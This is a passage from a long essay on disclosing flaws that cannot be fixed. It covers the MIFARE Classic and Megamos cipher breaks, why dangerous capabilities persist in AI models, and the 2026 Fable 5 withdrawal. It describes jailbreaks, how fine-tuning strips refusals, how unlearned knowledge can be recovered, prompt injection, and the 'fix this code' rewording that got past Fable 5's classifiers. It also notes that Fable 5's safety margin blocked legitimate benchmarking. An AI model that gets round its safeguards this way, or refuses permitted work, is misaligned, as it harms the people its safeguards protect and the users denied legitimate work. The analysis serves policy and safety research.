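For the second explanation, AURORAGOLD shows that at least one powerful agency looked for these weaknesses and did not report them to the people who could have reduced them. It doesn't show that any government held back a repair. Briggs, who had every reason to be angry, blamed the CISA affair on the agency's wish to stay on good terms with the carriers and did not mention intelligence gathering. And the UK, which has one of the world's most capable signals intelligence agencies, was the country that banned leasing. GCHQ may have other ways in, so the ban may not have reduced its access much, but a government determined to protect this kind of access would be very unlikely to impose such a ban.

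Lack of liability therefore seems the better explanation for the United States and Britain. State interest matters more where the state controls the operator, as in Vietnam, because the body that would have to order the repair may be sending the queries itself. The two causes also reinforce each other through the market for leased addresses. Government clients pay surveillance companies, which pay operators for the addresses, and that income gives operators a reason not to look closely at what those companies send.

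## The MIFARE Classic card and the Megamos car key

MIFARE Classic is a chip in access cards, and Megamos Crypto is a chip in car keys. Each relied on a secret cipher, and the researchers Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult helped break both. In each case the only complete fix was new hardware, and a company went to court to stop the researchers from publishing. A Dutch judge refused to stop them in 2008, and an English judge granted an injunction in 2013.

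### A secret cipher with a 48-bit key

Philips introduced MIFARE Classic in the mid-1990s, and NXP, its former chip division, still sold it in 2008. Passengers paid fares with it in London, where it was called the Oyster card, and in Dutch trials of a national transport card. It also opened the doors of offices, ministries and military bases. Computable (2008), a Dutch computing magazine, put worldwide sales at about a billion, and SecureIDNews (2008) reported two million Dutch building passes.

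The card and the reader use a cipher called CRYPTO1 to check that they share a secret key. NXP did not publish the cipher, so outside experts could not look for faults before customers bought the card. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had peeled a chip apart layer by layer and reconstructed much of the cipher. They held back some findings because they feared legal action. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the rest, partly by studying the messages between cards and readers.

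A computer testing a billion keys per second could try all 281 trillion or so possible 48-bit keys in just over three days. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) describes a much faster method. The cipher has a 48-bit register that shifts by one position at each step, and each bit of output depends only on alternate positions. An attacker can therefore work on two 24-bit halves almost separately, with about 17 million possibilities each, and then run the register backwards to get the key. According to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008), the calculation took less than a second and needed only a little data from a genuine reader. Some buildings used one key for all their cards, so an attacker who got it from the reader at the door could copy any employee's card.

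### The government hears first

*The Fall of a Tiny Star* (Garcia and Jacobs, 2016) is an insiders' account of what followed, and Dutch official documents support most of its dates. When a breakthrough looked likely in February 2008, the group moved all the work into one office and encrypted its files and messages. On Friday 7 March they copied a card and opened a secured door in their own university.

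Bart Jacobs, who led the group, had already planned for the university to tell the government first, then NXP, then the public, and to publish the technical paper some months later. Jacobs called the university's chairman, a former senior civil servant, who watched the door open and passed the news to the cabinet.

That evening a manager at the government's cryptography bureau, part of the intelligence service AIVD, phoned Jacobs. Two of the bureau's experts came to Nijmegen on Saturday afternoon and confirmed that the attack worked. The government raised the national alert level that weekend, tightened access to sensitive buildings and notified friendly agencies abroad. NXP learned of the attack on Sunday and saw the demonstration on Monday. Its representative wanted the flaw kept secret for as long as possible, and was unhappy that the government had been told first.

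Telling the government before the maker reverses the usual order of disclosure, but it made sense because NXP could not repair the cards, while the government could post guards at its own doors. The government's own experts also quickly confirmed the flaw, which gave it a reason to act before any details were public. DNS operators had no such confirmation that July, and US-CERT later got no early notice of Spectre and Meltdown.

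On Wednesday 12 March the interior minister, Guusje ter Horst, informed parliament, and the university held a press conference. NXP had seen a draft of the university's statement and complained that it would help criminals, but the AIVD's experts were comfortable with it. Parliament was already due to debate the transport card that week, so it would have been hard for the government to say nothing.

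Not everyone responsible for other buildings got advice in time for the announcement. According to the interior ministry's letter to parliament of 11 July (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2008), the ministries' top civil servants received a letter on 13 March, and their security officers received a list of protective measures on 17 March. Municipalities, provinces and operators of vital services heard from the minister only after 19 March, at least a week after the press conference.

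### Seven months of guards and card holders

Ter Horst told a parliamentary committee on 19 March that there was no acute risk while the details remained unpublished, according to the lower house's record of the meeting, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (Tweede Kamer, 2008). This was too confident, because Nohl and Plötz had already reconstructed much of the cipher and someone else could have completed the work. Five ministries used the chip in their passes. The interior ministry had begun comparing the photograph on each pass with the person carrying it, which is a good defence against a copied chip and needs no new technology.

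Prisons also used the chip. Albayrak (2008), the deputy justice minister, told parliament in August that prisons had increased visual checks and recorded no incidents. The AIVD tested and approved a shielded card holder that blocks attempts to read a pass secretly, and several government bodies had introduced it by the end of October.

Some measures were weaker than they sounded. The interior ministry's system blocked a pass if someone presented it twice. Arda Gerkens, an opposition member, pointed out in a December debate that an intruder with a copied pass could enter first, and the system would then lock out the real owner (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2009).

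These measures were all mitigations. The AIVD concluded that the ministries would eventually need a different chip, and the government planned to put one in a new pass, the Rijkspas. In March ter Horst hoped to introduce it that year, but in September the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken moved the date to April 2009 because the new chip needed more physical tests. The ministry said it might eventually buy up to 500,000 passes. The first replacement would therefore come thirteen months after the discovery, even though the government had known about the flaw from the first day.

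The defence ministry instead issued new passes containing the cracked chip. The Ministerie van Defensie (2008) explained that its old passes were out of stock and their manufacturer no longer supported them, so it could not give passes to new employees. The ministry took extra security measures and planned to join the Rijkspas later.

The transport card raised a different problem because its operators were still introducing it. Reviewers from Royal Holloway, University of London, concluded in April that the card had to be replaced and that its successor should not use a secret algorithm, according to the Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat (2008). The operators went ahead with the old chip anyway. They had to prepare a plan for replacing it if fraud became widespread, and the replacement would take six to eighteen months.

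### NXP goes to court

NXP at first congratulated the researchers, and one of its directors brought them a large bottle of wine. The company offered to work with them under a non-disclosure agreement, but Jacobs refused to sign because he feared NXP could use it to stop him from talking to journalists or members of parliament.

The group planned to present its paper at a conference in Spain in October and sent NXP a copy in June. NXP wanted the paper delayed until 2010. The university offered to let an arbitrator decide the date, but Computable reported that NXP declined. In July, NXP asked a court in Arnhem for an injunction.

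NXP made a serious argument that some customers would need years to change their systems, and that published details would let criminals attack them in the meantime. But the judge ruled against NXP on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), a summary by a digital rights group, explains that an injunction would have restricted freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, so NXP had to show convincingly that there was a pressing social need for one.

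The judge found that NXP had not done so. The short-term security risk was unproven, and the public had a strong interest in learning about the chip's faults so that people could protect themselves. The judge also found that the university had acted with due care. Any damage to NXP would come from making and selling a defective chip, which was NXP's responsibility.

That last point is convincing as an answer to NXP's claim about its own losses, but less convincing when applied to building owners, who had not designed the chip and would suffer the harm from a break-in whoever was to blame.

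The judge may also have underestimated how soon attack tools would appear. The AIVD had warned in the spring that such tools would follow soon after publication. The paper came out at the beginning of October, and by 28 October members of parliament were asking about freely available software for copying the cards. The interior ministry acknowledged that the risk of intruders had grown. Still, the government had received no reports of transport card fraud by 11 December.

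### Volkswagen's injunction

Megamos Crypto is part of an immobiliser, a device that stops a car's engine from starting unless it detects the right key. A chip in the key has to prove to the car that it holds a secret number. Volkswagen and several other manufacturers used Megamos Crypto.

Verdult, Garcia and Baris Ege found that the Megamos cipher's internal state was only 56 bits long, although its key was 96 bits. They also found that some manufacturers had chosen weak keys, which a laptop could recover in a few minutes. Another attack let them work out the key by rewriting it on the chip piece by piece. They tested this attack on real cars and started the engine with a device imitating the key. The whole process took about 30 minutes.

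The researchers said they notified the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present the paper in Washington, and urged it to tell its customers. Volkswagen appears to have learned of the paper only in the spring of 2013.

Volkswagen and Thales, the company behind the cipher, then sued the researchers and their universities, according to the IPKat (2013), an intellectual property blog. The companies would accept a version of the paper without the algorithm, but the researchers wanted to publish the full paper. On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, an order that applies until a trial settles the matter.

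English law also protects freedom of expression, and a judge may normally stop a publication before trial only if the claimant is likely to win. Birss thought Volkswagen was likely to win because of where the algorithm had come from. The researchers had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a program sold online for making car keys, and nobody had shown that its seller had obtained the algorithm lawfully. Motorlaw (2013), a lawyer's blog, highlights the judge's view that the program's origin was "murky" and that the researchers had not checked it properly. Publishing the algorithm could therefore be a breach of confidence, as York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains.

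Mr Justice Birss also weighed the public interest. He accepted that academic freedom was valuable, but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars, which he thought publication would make easier to steal. An injunction would only delay publication if the researchers won at trial, but nobody could make the algorithm secret again once it was published.

The case never went to trial. The parties eventually agreed on a version of the paper that left out one sentence describing a component of the chip's calculations. The researchers presented *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* in August 2015, two years later than planned.

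### Thieves and owners

The two judges disagreed about the danger of publication, but the facts of their cases also differed. The Radboud group had worked out CRYPTO1 by studying the product, so NXP could not easily argue that its information was stolen. If the Megamos team had taken a chip apart, as Nohl and Plötz did, Volkswagen's claim would have been much weaker, although the paper would have been just as useful to a thief.

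Owners also differed in what they could do with the information. A ministry can put a guard at the door, while a driver can buy a mechanical steering lock but can't change how the engine recognises its key, and few drivers read cryptography papers. In *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer* (2008), Schneier argued that publishing flaws such as the one in the Oyster card improves security in the long run. This is probably right about future products. The new Dutch pass, for example, was based on recognised public standards, which ter Horst (2009) contrasted with a cipher that outsiders had been unable to check. But people who still own the old products often don't benefit from the better ones.

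The best evidence that publication helps existing owners comes from the Dutch case, where the public warning came seven months before the technical details. Owners needed only the warning to protect themselves. Volkswagen's proposal for an edited paper would similarly have separated the warning from the technical details, but readers could not have fully checked the attacks without the algorithm.

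What the English injunction achieved is less clear. Serious criminals could already buy Tango Programmer and extract the algorithm from it, as the researchers had. They would still have had to invent the attacks, so the delay probably did make some thefts harder. But two years is short compared with the life of a car, and the injunction did not require Volkswagen to replace anything in that time.

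### The cards and cars still in use

Fully fixing a car with a Megamos chip would require replacing both the keys and the immobiliser. In 2015 Volkswagen said its newest Golf and Passat models resisted the attack, but this did not help owners of older cars. The researchers noted that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more. There is no reliable count of the affected cars still on the road. Nor is there one of thefts that used these attacks, because it is seldom possible to tell how a thief started a stolen car.

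MIFARE Classic cards stayed in use longer than the Dutch reviewers had hoped. Garcia and Jacobs had criticised an early Dutch assessment that transport fraud would not be profitable, but they later conceded that the assessment was right. Without large losses, many operators had little reason to replace the cards quickly. Meijer and Verdult (2015), in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, found that the MIFARE Classic was still the most widely used contactless smartcard in the world seven years after the court case. Some operators had bought hardened versions that resisted the earlier attacks that needed only the card. Meijer and Verdult recovered a key from one of these in about five minutes on an ordinary laptop, after a few minutes of wireless contact.

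In 2020 a Chinese manufacturer released a compatible card designed to block every known attack of this kind. Four years later, in *MIFARE Classic*, Teuwen broke that card too and found a hidden backdoor in it. Quarkslab, the security company where Teuwen works, found such cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India. Quarkslab called the protocol "intrinsically broken" because an attacker with access to a matching reader can always recover the keys from any version of the card.

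## Why a dangerous capability stays in a trained model

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or making a pathogen more infectious. Unlike a chip, a model is a computer file, and its developer can change any part of it in seconds. But nobody knows exactly which parts to change to remove a capability, and most of the methods developers have tried only hide it.

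### What training leaves behind

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mainly of a long list of numbers called weights, which are random at first. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the errors smaller. Engineers write the program that makes these adjustments, but they don't program in any knowledge of chemistry or computer security. The model learns whatever helps it predict the text. Each skill is spread over many weights, and most of those weights also serve other skills, so a programmer can't remove a skill by deleting a line of code.

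Developers also can't fully predict what a model will learn. GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in them (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). A more serious example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

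### Safeguards

Developers mostly leave dangerous capabilities in place and add safeguards to stop users from using them. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters that read what users send and what the model replies, and limit who gets access. Filters and access limits don't change the model's weights. Refusal training does, but it mainly affects when the model uses a skill, and the skill remains.

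A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have blocked. It works because the model already has the skill. The safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model went through thousands of hours of testing, but the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not yet possible for any developer.

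Someone with a copy of a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak. They can run the model without the filters and remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, researchers got past the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

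### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the capability itself from a finished model. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model further to change its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. This training pushes the activations for dangerous text in a random direction and keeps those for ordinary text as they were. Afterwards, the model does little better than chance on dangerous questions.

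In an early experiment, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so retraining should not have helped if the remaining facts were gone. But the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on them.

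Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on a test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Each question had four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 70%, and the unlearned versions scored between 24% and 32%. Attacks that only changed the prompt raised the unlearned versions' scores to 39% at most. When the researchers could also alter the model, seven of the eight versions recovered to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but it could barely write fluent text. Fine-tuning could undo even leading methods within 16 steps (small adjustments of the weights). *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites another comparison with a similar result, in which unlearning and refusal training both mainly obscured knowledge.

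Unlearning therefore looked fairly good against people who can only type prompts, but later tests were less encouraging. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) found that the best of several prompt attacks raised one unlearned model's biology score from 27% to 62%. With RMU, the same model stayed at 28%, but its score on harmless questions about closely related topics fell from 100% to 26%. On a second model, RMU hardly changed the score on a general knowledge exam, but the score on the related questions still fell from 98% to 47%. An AI model wrote the related questions, and a human expert checked only the ones on computer security. Still, drops this large are strong evidence that the dangerous and harmless knowledge share weights.

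The knowledge probably returns so easily because unlearning leaves most of the model intact. A model processes text in a series of layers, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning hardly changed the activations in the first two-thirds of them. The model apparently still processes the sensitive information and is steered away from the answer only near the end.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training a model to behave as if it lacks a capability does not necessarily remove the capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, which an evaluator would have had no reason to expect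 from the outputs alone.

Newer methods are designed to avoid both problems. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) restricts the changes to directions that the model hardly uses for harmless questions in the same field. A standard method lost half its effect within 30 steps of fine-tuning, while Ronchetti's resisted fine-tuning for all 100 steps of the test. However, one version of Ronchetti's method had removed little to begin with, lowering accuracy on hazardous security questions from 41.1% to 39.1% on one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% on another.

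### Leaving the knowledge out

The alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. A weaker filter used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

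The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get, because the research dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

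Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. In tests, the filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a relevant passage. An attacker could supply anything that is easy to find by letting the model search the web. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer could benefit from this by keeping hazardous material in a separate database and giving only trusted users access.

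Rathi and Radford have since made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. Filtering whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 as much computation.

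In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning it took to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. With about a billion weights, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model.

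These figures are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, most likely because the two teams measured different things. One measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on particular facts. An attacker needs the facts, so their test is probably a better measure of the danger, although it used multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models.

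Another problem is deciding what to remove. When the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). Shilov and colleagues instead reserved a small part of the model for the unwanted topic. Text labelled as being on that topic could change only those weights, which they set to zero after training. They tested this by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU. A strict filter did equally well, but it also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

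None of these training experiments tried to remove hacking skill, which would probably be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from its skill at programming, and filtering out everything that teaches programming would remove one of the main reasons people buy the model.

### How far the hardware comparison goes

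A hosted model runs on servers its developer owns or rents, so the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company moved to disable both models for all customers the same day. No chip maker can recall its processors this way. But withdrawing a model also removes everything useful it does, and the dangerous capability remains in the stored weights, where it can be used again if the developer restores access or somebody steals a copy.

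Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot change or recall the copies. The problem is less severe with a flawed chip, because the owner of a computer affected by Spectre is usually the person at risk and so has a reason to install the mitigation. Someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to remove the safeguards from their copy, and the potential victims have no control over that copy. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to be only six to twelve months behind hosted ones. If that still holds, withdrawing a hosted model delays wider access to its capabilities by about a year at most.

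A developer can also train a successor without the capability, much as a chip maker redesigns its next processor. Lee and colleagues found that this can work even if the developer starts from an imperfectly unlearned model. They trained a new model, with random initial weights, to imitate the unlearned one. It learned the wanted skills and, in the best cases, was almost as slow to relearn the unwanted ones as a model never trained on them. Another version, which only partly scrambled the old weights, came close to the result of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing. These were mostly very small models, and training a successor does not remove the capability from existing copies of the old model.

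A new generation of memory chips or AI models can be less safe than the last. DDR4 memory cells were easier to disturb than DDR3 cells, and Mythos Preview was far better at writing attacks than Anthropic's previous models.

### Is a capability a flaw?

The strongest objection to comparing capabilities with flaws is that designers don't want flaws, while a capability is often the product itself. Security teams pay for a model that finds weaknesses so they can repair them. Carlini and colleagues compare such models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, although attackers could benefit first if developers release the models carelessly. Anthropic sells these models and so has an interest in this view,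 but the history of fuzzers supports it.

Spectre was also a design working as intended, as Kocher argued, but chip makers still had to warn people and prepare mitigations. So a harmful property may need disclosure whether or not anyone calls it a flaw.

This reply doesn't fully remove the difference. Customers would have welcomed an equally fast processor without Spectre's leak, but a model that finds weaknesses for defenders will find the same weaknesses for attackers, because the task is the same. SS7 is a closer parallel, since the same query can help to deliver a text or to track a person. A jailbreak, however, is an ordinary flaw, because the safeguard failed to block a request that the developer meant it to block.

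Prompt injection is closer to Spectre. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read while working for somebody else. For example, a job applicant could put invisible text in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about such attacks in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C compares them with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can fix that completely by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

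David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. Training the model to ignore suspicious instructions makes attacks harder, but limiting what the system can do is more dependable. For instance, a model that reads email from strangers should have no more power than a stranger would. David C advises organisations to treat whatever these measures don't prevent as a residual risk, and says a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

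## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could break into computers better than almost any human expert. This ability came from the model's skill at programming, so the company had no practical way to remove it. Anthropic first gave the model only to organisations that could use it to repair their software. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters meant to block hacking. Researchers at Amazon got past the filters within days, and a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after adding another filter.

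### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in software before attackers had anything comparable. The model had already found flaws in every browser and operating system, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). It could find flaws even in some open-source software that human researchers had studied for decades. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that it could also combine several flaws into a complete attack without help.

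Glasswing applied coordinated disclosure to a capability by giving the model first to the people who could repair the software. But Anthropic still told the public about the capability in a 244-page description of the model, the first it had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Kaminsky had similarly announced the danger in DNS but withheld the method. An outsider guessed that method in 13 days, whereas a rival developer would have to train its own model to match Mythos.

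The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations got access. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would provide up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Breakthrough* reported that the company intended to develop safeguards that would let it release other models of this class, and to introduce some of those safeguards with a forthcoming Opus model.

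Anthropic coordinated the April release with US national security agencies and consulted them about the 40 additional organisations. For the US government, this was much better than the Spectre embargo, when no chip maker informed US-CERT. Other countries had less reason to welcome the release, because all the launch partners were American. The announcement alarmed foreign governments and companies, and many asked for access to protect their own systems.

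The choice of partners caused trouble, as it had with Spectre. The US government approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for such a link. A source close to the company said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. But the dispute damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* also traces the later order partly to this expansion.

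### What the partners did with the head start

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the company's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

The figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws that partners found, not the number repaired. Repairing a flaw usually takes longer than finding it, because someone has to check the report, then write and test a patch, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

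Each unrepaired flaw is effectively under embargo, but an attacker with a comparable model could find it independently. Fable 5, a model of the same class, was released to the public only nine weeks after Glasswing began. The partners had found thousands of flaws by then, but many were probably still unrepaired, so public safety depended heavily on Fable's safeguards.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

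On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, while only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

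The most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block the model's answer when they detect a dangerous hacking task. Anthropic also trained the model to refuse such tasks, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, so Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. With this margin, a user who finds a small gap in the filter should usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

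The margin also blocked legitimate work. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On ProgramBench, its rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said the company had notified the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and that the government did not object. Anthropic later said that it had received explicit approval. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that a jailbreak was possible, so officials who approved the release could have known it too.

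### "Fix this code"

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing a model that its own cloud service offered to customers. Its researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

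This description comes from Katie Moussouris, who co-authored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and reviewed the paper for Anthropic. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

A model must find a flaw before it can fix it, so its patches can also show an attacker where the flaws are. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable had written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. This is closer to Moussouris's account than it sounds, because a script that tests a patch may have to attempt the attack that the patch should stop.

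### Who heard first?

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the bypass. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had brought up the bypass during a call already scheduled on another subject. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings.

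It is less certain whether Anthropic had the report before the government did. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic before Jassy's call, but they name no source. Three days before they published, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that the date of Amazon's first contact with Anthropic was unclear.

Anthropic wrote on the evening of 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic therefore had the report by then, apparently not from the government, so Amazon is the most likely source. Moussouris's account also suggests that Anthropic sent her the paper before the order, although Axios reported that she became involved after the shutdown.

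Amazon probably told Anthropic directly, and may have done so before telling the government. But Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic can hardly have had more than two days' notice before the government heard, compared with the 45 days CERT/CC usually allows. Telling the government first made sense for the MIFARE Classic card, because its maker could not repair it, but Anthropic could change its filter and had a new one ready in less than three weeks.

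The two sides also disagree about how much time the government gave Anthropic. Officials said they spent hours on Friday 12 June asking the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* includes one account that describes the order as a last resort. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

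### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. They wrote that other models could review code in the same way, and that withdrawing Fable took a valuable tool from defenders. Most signatories had not read Amazon's paper, according to Moussouris. Their letter is therefore better evidence of what defenders need than of how much the bypass revealed.

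Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which the researchers already knew about or had planted, so it does not show what Fable would have done with harder code. If "fix this code" also worked on a program with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, the bypass would have given an attacker something new. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no such ability. But the company had just lost its newest products, so an independent test would be more convincing.

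The government had a reasonable argument for treating Fable differently from other models. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because none had reached Mythos's level. A gap in a filter matters more when the model behind it is more capable, even if the first person to find the gap gets nothing remarkable from the model.

Officials also thought that Anthropic was not taking the problem seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes from the post. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both sides may be describing the same conversations.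 Cai and Haslett report that Amodei spent three calls arguing that the bypass was narrow, and officials who wanted the model withdrawn that day could easily have heard this as a refusal.

The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for the export limits. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. The company was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, though Sacks denied any connection. A better filter on Fable would not have resolved the legal dispute or the suspicions about Chinese access.

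Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. This is a strong objection, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks would require a complete fix, and only mitigations exist.

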